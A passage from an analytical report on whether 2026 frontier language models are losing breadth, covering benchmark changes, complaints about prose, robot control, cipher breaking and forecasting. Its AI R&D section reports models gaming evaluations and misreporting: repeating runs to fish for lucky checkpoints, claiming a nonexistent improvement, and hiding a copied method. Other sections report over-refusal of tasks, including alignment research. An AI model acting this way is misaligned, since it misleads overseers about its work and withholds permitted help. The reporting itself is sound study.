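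How much computing power a model uses while answering can also change its profile. Amin lists GPT-5.4 at two reasoning settings, with science scores of 84.2 and 92.0, and reports that the residual rises by 7.8 points without retraining. The table gives the same coding score, 77.2, for both settings, so the whole rise comes from the science scores. If longer reasoning also improved coding, the true shift would be smaller. Still, a tester who compared one release at its standard setting with another at its highest setting could mistake a difference in reasoning time for a difference in training.

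More reasoning helps more on some tests than on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 55.1% at low effort to 65.4% at maximum effort. But on MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools over many steps, its score fell from 62.7% at high effort to 59.5% at maximum. Sonnet 4.6 also scored higher on a finance test at maximum effort than at high effort, but slightly lower on a test of diagnosing software failures.

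Developers may limit reasoning on purpose to save money. DeepSeek trained V3.2 to keep its reasoning short, and also produced a version called Speciale with a looser limit. On GPQA Diamond, Speciale used 16,000 tokens per question and scored 85.7, while the standard version used 7,000 and scored 82.4. On one mathematics contest, Speciale scored 99.2 and the standard version scored 92.5. The gap between the two versions reflects DeepSeek's target price more than a trade-off between science and mathematics.

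Most of Amin's scores come from the models' developers, and outside testers can get different results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 74% on SWE-bench Verified and 90% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek reported 80.6% and 90.1%. The model's residual from Amin's line would be +2.3 with DeepSeek's scores and +5.6 with CAISI's, a large enough difference to move it from "balanced" to "reasoning-rich".

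In CAISI's results, the measured gap between models also depends heavily on the choice of coding test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, but by 34 points (78% to 44%) on PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built and kept private. A residual based on PortBench would have made V4 Pro look weak at coding rather than close to the trend.

### Amin's predictions so far

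Two of Amin's seven dated predictions can now be checked against published scores. One is that the five best scores on SWE-bench Verified would lie within 2 points of one another by December 2026, and a spread of more than 5 points would count as failure. The paper's list of April releases includes Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6%, 7 points above the fifth-best score. *Section 6*, a digest of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports 93.9% for that model, which widens the spread to about 13 points. On these scores, the prediction fails. Later models may have closed the gap, but developers now often report other coding tests.

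Amin also predicted that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, would correlate more strongly with GPQA Diamond than with SWE-bench Verified. This holds for 12 models whose scores appear in the tables from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Amin, with correlations of about 0.96 and 0.78. Two exams in expert knowledge were likely to be closely related anyway, so this result offers little support for the rest of the theory.

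The predictions about particular developers are harder to settle. Google's residual was predicted to stay above +3 for its next two releases after May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates Gemini 3.5 Flash to 19 May and Gemini 3.6 Flash to 21 July. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) report coding results on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test, instead of SWE-bench Verified, so the formula cannot be applied. DeepSeek's residual was predicted to stay negative, although it had already turned positive with V4 Pro in April. A prediction about instruction following needs scores from at least eight models on a test that few developers report, and the other two predictions have deadlines in 2027.

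The paper also counts five releases from April 2026 as confirmation because all of them fell within its 95% prediction interval. That interval extends 16.2 points either side of the line. For a model with a predicted score of 87, it runs from about 71 to above the maximum possible score, so nearly any frontier model would fall within it. One of the five, GLM-5.1, has the same two scores in the table as its predecessor, GLM-5.

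### Losses in developers' own tables

Comparing the same test across two versions is a simpler way to look for absolute losses. Developers do publish some, and most are small.

| Releases | Test | Earlier version | Later version | A subsequent release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to May 2025 | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 86.7 | 83.0 | 88.0 (June 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to May 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 84.0 | 83.0 | 86.4 (June 2025) |
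| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9 | 80.8 | 87.6 (Opus 4.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | MCP-Atlas, maximum effort | 62.3 | 59.5 | 79.1 (Opus 4.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | MMMLU (57 subjects in 14 languages) | 89.5 | 89.3 | – |

The Gemini update best fits the suspicion that developers trade breadth for coding. Google promoted the May version for its coding, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 70.4 to 75.6 while its mathematics and science scores slipped. The losses were small, though. The 3.7-point drop on the 2025 AIME is about one of its 30 problems, and the 1-point drop on GPQA Diamond is about two of its 198 questions. Within a month, Google had released another version that beat the March scores on both tests. Any trade-off was therefore brief, and it isn't possible to tell from the scores whether it came from the coding work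 or from chance.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost a tenth of a point on SWE-bench Verified, which is half a problem out of 500. Anthropic averaged the result over 25 runs, so random variation should have little effect on it. Changing the prompt to encourage more testing and tool use raised the score to 81.4%, a larger change than the drop between releases.

The 2.8-point drop on MCP-Atlas is larger, but it also depends on the effort setting. At high effort, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7%, slightly above Opus 4.5. Anthropic put the lower figure in its main table to avoid picking the more flattering one. The later score of 79.1% for Opus 4.7 comes from Google's table and probably reflects some change in the test conditions, because the same table lists Sonnet 4.6 at 69.5%, while Anthropic had reported 61.3%. Even allowing for a difference of that size, Opus 4.7 did considerably better than Opus 4.5.

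The gains in the same release were much larger than the losses, and many were outside coding. Opus 4.6 rose from 37.6% to 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and from 87.0% to 91.3% on GPQA Diamond. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* lists further results, including a rise from 69.4% to 78.3% in reading figures from biology papers and a large jump on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional understanding. Mowshowitz saw the flat coding score as partly a good sign, since a developer training for the benchmarks would probably have raised it. It is hard to describe this release as sacrificing breadth for code, because science and abstract reasoning improved while the best-known coding score did not.

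Sonnet 4.6 similarly scores below Sonnet 4.5 on only two tests in Anthropic's main comparison. Its score is lower by 0.2 points on MMMLU and by 0.1 points on simulated telephone-company support, a saturated test on which both models score about 98%.

Comparing models at different settings can make a loss look much larger than it is, as OpenAI's recent models show. In Amin's table, GPT-5.2 Pro scores 93.2 on GPQA Diamond and GPT-5.4 at its standard setting scores 84.2, a drop of 9 points. But at its highest setting GPT-5.4 scores 92.0, or 93.0 according to the comparison table that DeepSeek published with V4 Pro. This reduces the difference to about a point or less, or two questions at most. CAISI then measured GPT-5.5 at 96%.

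These tables are better at showing gains than losses because developers choose what goes into them. Google's results for Gemini 3.5 Flash show improvements over Gemini 3 Flash in coding, tool use, computer operation and financial analysis, which are also the kinds of work developers have been training for. A model could improve on all of them while writing worse prose, and the scores would not show it. The small number of published losses is therefore evidence mainly about well-measured abilities that developers care about.

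### A leading model with a weakness in software engineering

Outside benchmarks are useful for this reason, and one of the newest seems to show an unexpected weakness in its top-scoring model. The research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx on 1 November 2026, with 206 difficult tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, but describes it as bad at software engineering. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%, and the best model from any other developer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%.

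A model that leads across specialist fields but does poorly in software would be surprising if reinforcement learning on code were producing narrow programmers. But this result compares Astra with rival models, so it would count as an absolute loss only if Astra also did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the same software tasks. Astra is also too new for a later release to have fixed the weakness.

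The small number of tasks limits what anyone can conclude about a single field. If the tasks were split evenly, each field would have about 19. For a model that solves a fifth of them, the standard error would be about 9 points, so two or three tasks could change its position considerably. Even the overall lead of 2.9 points over Fable 5.2 amounts to only about six tasks.

Refusals make some comparisons harder to interpret. Safety filters stop certain models from attempting some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, and GDPx normally counts those tasks as failures. Kan and colleagues think this probably explains why Gemini 4 Neon did best in biology. They also found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker filters than GPT-6 Astra, but that the model itself now refuses tasks that the older filters blocked. A score can therefore fall between releases because a model refuses more tasks,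 even if it is just as capable. To allow for this, Kan and colleagues also published a ranking that excludes those three fields and gives partial credit for law and finance.

GDPx is limited to the fields where its designers expect the most capable models to have the greatest impact, and it leaves out others, such as government and real estate. The designers think OpenAI's newest models are extremely capable but very unpleasant to work with, and they blame very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor examples for supervised fine-tuning. This explanation is a guess, because OpenAI has not described the training in detail. If it is right, better examples might make the models easier to work with even if OpenAI did just as much reinforcement learning.

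## Reports that newer models write worse

Writing is the best-known ability that newer models have supposedly lost, though the results tables that developers publish at release rarely cover it. OpenAI's chief executive and an Anthropic engineer have both accepted part of the complaint and linked it to work on coding. The measurements are more mixed. They suggest that some models released in 2026 give explanations that people find hard to follow, and that Anthropic has since partly corrected this.

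### What the developers have said

At a town hall with developers on 26 January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a question about users who found GPT-5.2's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, adding that he hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5 had. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he explained that OpenAI had chosen to put coding and reasoning first, and on his account it could choose differently next time.

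On 23 September 2026, Jackson Kernion, who works on fine-tuning Claude at Anthropic, gave a more detailed explanation of why Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had been the last Anthropic model to write really well. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), he said Anthropic had optimised the later models more for mathematics and code, and had also trained them heavily to explain technical matters to other AI models. A language model can hold far more in working memory than a person can and picks up subtler hints, so an explanation that suits a model may seem overloaded with information to a person. Kernion compared the result to the speech of people who talk only among themselves, which they understand well but outsiders find puzzling.

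Kernion traced the problem to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic has not described this training, but a simple version would reward an explanation whenever a second model could use it to finish a task. An explanation full of undefined abbreviations might then earn the full reward. He proposed also rewarding short, easily understood explanations, and doing this more as training on mathematics and code increases. He thought Anthropic had found a better balance in Claude Opus 5.5 and said he had not been so happy with a model's writing since Opus 4.6, though he did not claim that Opus 5.5 wrote better than Opus 4.6.

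Kernion is in a good position to know how Anthropic trained these models, and employees seldom volunteer that their company's products have got worse. But Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 the day before, so the admission also made the new model look better. The report of his remarks contains no measurements.

Users had already named the style "Claudish". A June blog post (slhck.info, 2026) describes documents in which Claude argues against claims the reader has never seen, almost as if parts of the model's reasoning had ended up in its answer. The blogger also suspects reinforcement learning as the cause.

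Y Combinator, which funds startups, makes the boldest version of the claim in a list of businesses it would like to support. *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) reprints the entry in full. In it, Jared Friedman writes that models have become worse at writing as they have improved at coding and mathematics, and that they sound more robotic than the models of 2024 and 2025. He considers the problem structural because, in his view, the rewards that make models good at code also flatten their style. Friedman offers no data, and he was inviting founders to build a business to solve the problem.

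### Measurements of successive versions

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested whether recent models overuse constructions that psychologists have linked to slower reading. These include strings of nouns ("reader-patience budget"), nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and inanimate subjects paired with verbs for living things ("this asymmetry bites"). They collected 120 chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier.

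They compared this text with roughly similar human writing and with paraphrases of the text itself, which they made by using a translation program to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English. This changes the wording but keeps the meaning about the same, so if a construction disappears, the model could have avoided it.

All nine recent models used more rare word combinations than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things. In nearly every case, both features were also more common in a model's text than in paraphrases of that text made by translation. Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, whoever wrote the text, but it changed the older Llama models' text little, so it cannot account for the whole difference. In the Olmo family, whose developer publishes models from several stages of training,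 the difference grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the reasoning model. This suggests that post-training is a cause, but does not isolate one stage.

The results show an improvement from Claude Opus 5 to its successor, Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 scored lower on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult constructions, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. However, Clark and colleagues did not include Opus 4.6, so they cannot show whether Opus 5 wrote worse than that model. They predicted the text's difficulty from earlier research on human reading and did not ask anyone to read it.

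*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) also relies on prediction, and its results show why a single measure can mislead. AI-written text had a longer predicted reading time per word than human text and a vocabulary about 32% more varied, but each word was on average 6.5% less surprising given what came before it. A text can use uncommon words where the context makes them easy to guess. It can also contain many unusual pairs of neighbouring words, as Clark and colleagues found, and still be predictable to a reader who remembers all the earlier text.

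*AI Tells* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, compares articles by ten models on 9,974 topics with human articles from before ChatGPT. One measure is how far each model's word frequencies are from those of human writers. This distance fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, but rose from 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 for GPT-6 Astra. The two companies released their newer models in the same month, so the move away from human word choice is not industry-wide.

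Graphite also counted "tells", meaning words, phrases and patterns that a model uses at least twice as often as people do. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, gives the figures for four versions of Claude:

| Model | Tells |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3,746 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3,059 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,666 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,548 |

By this count, Opus 5 wrote more like a person than Opus 4.6, which Kernion remembered as the better writer. The count and Kernion's memory may differ partly because resembling ordinary web articles is not the same as writing well. Gregory Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, told Franzen that the study did not judge quality. Developers may also be removing the most notorious habits one by one, as Druck suspects. Opus 5.5 hardly ever uses an em dash, but it writes "can help you" eight times as often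 as Opus 5 does.

The kind of writing probably matters too. Graphite asked for articles, while many of the complaints concern what Claude tells people during long technical tasks. Clark and colleagues found that models' text differed less from its paraphrases in essays, each written from a single request, than in chats and coding sessions. They suspect that long exchanges encourage compression. If so, a model's explanations could become harder to read while its articles stayed the same or improved.

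### How training could make prose denser

Clark and colleagues tried to produce the problem deliberately. They used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most events allowed a longer and a shorter wording, for example with or without an optional "that", and both counted as correct. In some runs they also penalised length.

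People choose between the long and short forms according to context, for instance by keeping "that" when the next words are hard to predict. With no penalty for length or for drifting from the starting model, different runs settled on different habits, from never using the short form to always using it. Adding any length penalty without a drift penalty led every run to use the short form almost always. With a drift penalty, the preference for short forms grew more gradually.

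The model also began to drop "that" after "sure" and "so", which were not part of the training. But it moved towards the shorter form in only one of four unrelated choices of wording, and only when trained without the drift penalty.

Leaving out "that" is a much smaller change than writing unreadable prose, and frontier developers seldom say how they reward length. The experiment does show that a model's grammar can change when nobody has asked it to write differently, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on how easy they are to read. Clark and colleagues think verifiable rewards are the more likely source of pressure to save words, since earlier research found that training on human preferences favours longer answers. Kernion instead blames training in which models write for other models. A developer could have introduced either that training or the pressure to save words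 without the other.

Other parts of post-training besides reinforcement learning also change prose. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) compared short stories from successive training stages of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, by measuring how surprising each story was to a base model from the other family. Supervised fine-tuning made the stories about 9% less surprising for OLMo-2 and 25% less for Zephyr. OLMo-2's last stage, which includes RLVR, made little further difference: its stories were 7.0% less surprising than the base model's after preference training and 7.7% less after the last stage. The models' prose had therefore become more predictable before any RLVR, though they have only 7 billion parameters and went through far less reinforcement learning than a frontier model of 2026.

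### The trouble with AI judges

Because human readers are slow and expensive, developers and benchmark designers often ask a language model which of two texts is better. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, tested how well this works. The researchers collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts for which people had recorded a preference, and matched each pair for accuracy and length so that a judge would have to recognise the better writing. Language models asked directly for a verdict agreed with people 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

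Reward models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing reached 81.8%, compared with 52.7% for ordinary reward models, which only output a score. This weakness affects training as well as testing, because a developer who relies on an ordinary reward model to reward good prose gives the language model almost no information about style.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found that post-training made their small judge models more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the two stories appeared. Every judge could usually tell a story from the same words in random order when asked which text was "better". When asked which was "more creative", the post-trained judges no longer did so reliably, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Larger judges may be more reliable, but a creative writing benchmark needs evidence that its judge can pass a check like this.

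For one of its results, Graphite had Claude Opus 5 score articles on 1,000 topics for "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. Opus 5's own articles scored 16.75, Opus 5.5's 10.57, GPT-6 Astra's 7.91 and the human ones 6.65. Models often favour their own writing, but that would have made Opus 5 look better than its successor, so it cannot explain the improvement. Astra was closer to the human score than Opus 5.5 was, whereas Opus 5.5 was closer to people in word choice. Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise therefore depends on which measure is used, and neither measures quality.

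### What user complaints can show

Complaints come from people who do real work with the models and may notice problems that no benchmark covers. But complaints are weak evidence of how common a problem is. If ten million people use a model and one in ten thousand dislikes a change enough to post about it, there will be a thousand complaints, even if most of the other users prefer the new version. People also compare today's answers with their memory of an older model's, usually on different tasks.

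Selecting complaints can strengthen the impression that newer models write worse. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) gathers a week of Reddit posts from August by people who found Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT wordier, more theatrical and less reliable. Some had gone back to older models. The site exists to document AI's disadvantages, so its collection shows that some users hold this view, but not whether the typical user does. It also includes the reply that the models may have become more capable at the same time.

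The complaints also describe different faults. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, recounts that within a week of Opus 5's release on 24 July, users objected that it buried answers in explanation and rewrote large parts of a program to fix a small bug. After Opus 4.7 was released in April, users often objected that it refused too many requests. Only the first complaint is about prose, and it concerns length, whereas Kernion described explanations that were too dense. A long answer can have both faults, but shortening it might make it denser.

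### When the product changed and the model did not

In March and April 2026, many people reported that Claude had become less intelligent. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, published on 16 April, connected these complaints with a wider trend in which the best AI was going to those who could pay most. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* instead traced the reports to three changes in the software around the model, mainly in the company's programming tool, Claude Code.

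| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted earlier reasoning at every later turn | Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools |
| 16 to 20 April | A standing instruction limited text between tool uses to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | Coding quality fell, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

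Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. Claude Code users were right that something had got worse, but the model's training was not the cause. The three changes began at different times and reached different groups of users, so together they looked like a general decline.

The last change makes it especially hard to compare versions, because Anthropic introduced it on the day it released Opus 4.7. People who tried the model in Claude Code that week were also using the new instruction. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but a limit of 25 words could easily make a model's remarks more cryptic.

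Anthropic says it did not at first reproduce the problems in its tests or in its staff's own use of the product, so a company's failure to find a fault is weak evidence that users imagined it. Outsiders have to take much of this account on trust because customers cannot see the settings that a seller controls, as Maier points out. The three faults cannot explain the complaints about Opus 5, which came three months after Anthropic had fixed them all by 20 April. Kernion attributed the later decline in prose to training.

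### Default style and lost ability

A model that writes badly by default may still be able to write well. If a short instruction restores readable prose, the model still has the ability and training has changed only its default style.

Some users report that style rules improve newer models' writing. *Pairing with AI #2* describes giving Opus 5 rules based on Simplified Technical English, a standard that aircraft manufacturers use to keep repair manuals unambiguous, and after a few days calls the effect "transformational". Every's *taming opus 5* recommends similar rules about being concise. It also advises readers to judge the finished work separately from Claude's account of how it was done, since the work may be good even when the account is hard to follow. These are single users' impressions, and they concern clarity. An instruction to use short sentences may not help a novelist who misses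 an older model's humour or sense of character.

Opus 5.5 provides better evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents the model as a large advance on Opus 5 in programming, and Clark and colleagues found its text easier to read on nearly all their measures. If rewarding good code inevitably damaged prose, as Friedman argues, the two should not have improved together. The results better fit Kernion's view that a developer can counteract the damage by also rewarding clear explanations. Opus 5.5 might still write better with less training on code.

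Blind comparisons by human readers could distinguish a change in how models write by default from a loss of ability. OpenAI ran such comparisons for o1 in 2024, but neither Graphite nor Clark and colleagues did so for the Claude models. Readers would compare answers from Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to the same requests, once with no instruction about style and once with the same careful instruction for all three. About 400 independent comparisons between two models would be enough to put a 55% to 45% preference two standard errors from an even split. If readers preferred Opus 4.6 only when there was no instruction, the newer models would still be able to write as well but would not do so by default. The many people who never write such an instruction would then get worse writing from the newer models.

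## Unfamiliar tasks and comparisons with people

Language models first looked general because they could do things that nobody had trained them to do. The models of 2026 have made large gains in controlling robots, breaking historical ciphers and forecasting events. If models had lost their earlier generality, they should be improving at mathematics and code but not at tasks like these, which seem further from their training. It is harder to establish whether these tasks were outside the training.

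### Controlling robots

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it advertised the model's skill at operating a computer, including building 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that this jump in spatial reasoning made people wonder whether Astra could also control robots. The following week, a member of OpenAI's robotics staff connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five rounds, the painting was remarkably good.

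The robotics company XDOF has since tested two versions of Astra on its Ember-0 benchmark, which uses real two-armed robots. Each model makes 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks, such as tying a knot in a rope or tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. With 480 attempts per model, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

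A humanoid is harder to control than a pair of arms. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then makes ten scored attempts at each task in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

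Astra's successes were concentrated in a few tasks. It never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting parts on a conveyor, and, like every other model, it always walked to its goal without disturbing a package. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of its 60 attempts at the other tasks. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together put five dishes in the rack, and no model got any laundry into a washing machine. The benchmark is new, so these scores cover only one point in time.

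*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, covers a longer period and follows the best system of any kind. That system's relative capability, in effect its odds of beating an older reference system, rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and then more than 9-fold in three months. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over that year, then to 43%. General-purpose language models now hold the first two places, ahead of systems designed for robots. Part of the acceleration comes from this change of leader, so it does not show how quickly language models were improving before they took the lead.

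OpenAI has not said how much training in robot control, if any, these models received. After the publicity in September, it had an obvious reason to add some before GPT-6.2. The doubling on Ember-0 is therefore weaker evidence of untargeted progress than GPT-6 Astra's original skill, which OpenAI had not advertised at release.

Results also depend on how the tester connects the model to the robot. In Anthropic's experiments, models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose. Comparing scores from different set-ups is therefore a poor way to measure progress.

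### Breaking historical ciphers

In the autumn of 2026, people with little training in codebreaking began to solve ciphers with AI that had resisted experts for decades or centuries. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

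Some solutions needed very little human direction. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of Astra breaking a message encrypted with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The user asked only whether Astra could break any of the unbroken messages on a website. Astra chose a promising one, guessed that a place name appeared in it twice, wrote simulators of Enigma and the Bombe (the device wartime codebreakers used against it), and found the key.

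The record for earlier models is patchy. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, a case study of encrypted postcards, found that GPT-5.2 could already do most of the work of transcribing and deciphering them, but those postcards typically used simple substitution, where each letter has a fixed replacement. In February 2026, Tomokiyo mentioned on his blog, Cryptiana, that AI had failed a puzzle from a Japanese television series. The solver had to break a 36-digit number into its prime factors, 2^5 × 3^14 × 5^9 × 7^7 × 11^13 × 13^1, and read the exponents as positions in the alphabet to get ENIGMA. He did not name the model, and one failure is a weak baseline for judging later models.

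*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) offers a better comparison. Jaff had spent months asking frontier models to solve an important cipher without getting a verified solution. In August, Fable 5.1 took 44 minutes to solve a cipher that the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart printed in 1653. It consists of two lines of 32 numbers each and follows 32 numbered passages in the same book. Fable 5.1 used the first number to pick a word from the first passage, the second number to pick one from the second, and so on. The first letters of those words formed a rhyming prayer for Charles II. Jaff considers the solution self-verifying because each line has 32 letters and the two lines rhyme. Jaff thinks other models might also have solved this cipher, and credits Fable 5.1 mainly with noticing that it was unusually easy.

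None of this required a new theory of codebreaking. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) shows that Astra deciphered a German radio message from November 1918 with a key already printed in a book on German military ciphers. Earlier codebreakers may have passed over the key because the book dates its first use to 12 days after the message. Astra then checked its reading against the log of a British cruiser, which confirmed the ship's arrival in Sevastopol. Church likewise thinks AI mainly contributes persistence.

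Breaking ciphers may be close to the trained tasks, even if no developer has ever trained a model on a cipher, because RLVR on mathematics and code also rewards writing programs, trying many hypotheses and checking the results. The historian Benjamin Breen sees a similar pattern across his field. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), he expects historians working with current models to make numerous advances, which he says was not true a year earlier, but mainly on problems with digitised sources and answers that someone can clearly prove or disprove. The ciphers show that models have gained ability outside mathematics and software, but only in work that is easy to check.

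### Forecasting

Forecasting tests avoid the common problem of models being trained on the answers, because the answers do not exist yet. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it had been 20 points a year before that. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and which no AI had won before.

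This looks like broad progress, because forecasting requires knowledge of many subjects. But a developer could train a model specifically on forecasting, using the known answers to old questions as automatic rewards in reinforcement learning. Bot builders may also have improved how their bots search for news or combine forecasts. Running an old and a new model in the same bot would show how much of the gain came from the model.

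### Inventing a training method

Models have done much worse when a task called for a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to match a recent human invention they had never seen. This was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

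Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Over a similar running time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention its repeats in its write-up.

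A research test by the AI company Prime Intellect had a similar outcome. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, although the models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results.

These results are poor, but they are not evidence of narrowing. Leading developers say they are building automated AI researchers, so they want their models to do this work well. Owen and Bye think recent models score far better on it than models from a year earlier would have. Evidence that a model had lost an earlier ability to invent training methods would support the claim of narrowing, but nobody has found any.

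Epoch AI found a different limit with the card game Earthborne Rangers. It had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play 10 or 30 times, gave them the rulebook, a card database and a map, and encouraged them to take notes. Their scores hardly improved with practice and stayed far below the 20 out of 21 that an expert human scores. People may need dozens of games to master it, but they do get better. A model that learned from playing would depend less on its developer having trained it for the task.

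### Why it is hard to know what is unfamiliar

Developers seldom publish what they trained a model on, so an outsider cannot tell whether a task was new to it. If the training data contained the answer itself, success shows memory. If it contained many similar tasks, success shows the effect of ordinary training. Success shows transfer only if the data contained just the component skills.

Epoch AI's test shows how quickly a task can become familiar. Before Owen and Bye published their results, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra then got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not disclose this, but it had searched the code it was given for the method's name. Someone unfamiliar with SDPO might have thought the model had invented the approach. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed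 experiments. Neither model matched the original paper, even with prior exposure to the idea.

Old failures can also mislead. A cipher may have stayed unsolved in 2025 because the models were too weak, or because hardly anyone had asked them to solve it. Publicity about the first solutions presumably drew more people to the remaining ciphers, so the rush after mid-September reflects both better models and more attempts. Jaff's months of failed attempts are more informative than the number of solved ciphers because they show that someone had been trying.

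A wide range of abilities could also come from a wide range of training tasks. If a developer trains a model on thousands of kinds of task, few are left out, and the model may look general with little transfer between tasks. Whether an ability comes from transfer or direct training makes no difference to someone who needs a cipher broken, but it matters for predicting how the model will do on a task its developer has not thought of.

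### Measuring jaggedness

Another way to judge generality is to compare a model's strengths and weaknesses with those of people. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* contrasts models' advanced reasoning with their trouble reading clocks. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness.

A contrast like this describes one moment, so it cannot show that models are becoming more uneven. It also doesn't imply that models have got worse at anything. If one model scores 10% on both clocks and hard mathematics, and its successor scores 50% on clocks and 90% on mathematics, the gap has grown from zero to 40 points even though the new model is much better at both.

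Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to track such changes. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, start by expressing a model's score on each task in terms of human performance:

z = (x − μ) / σ

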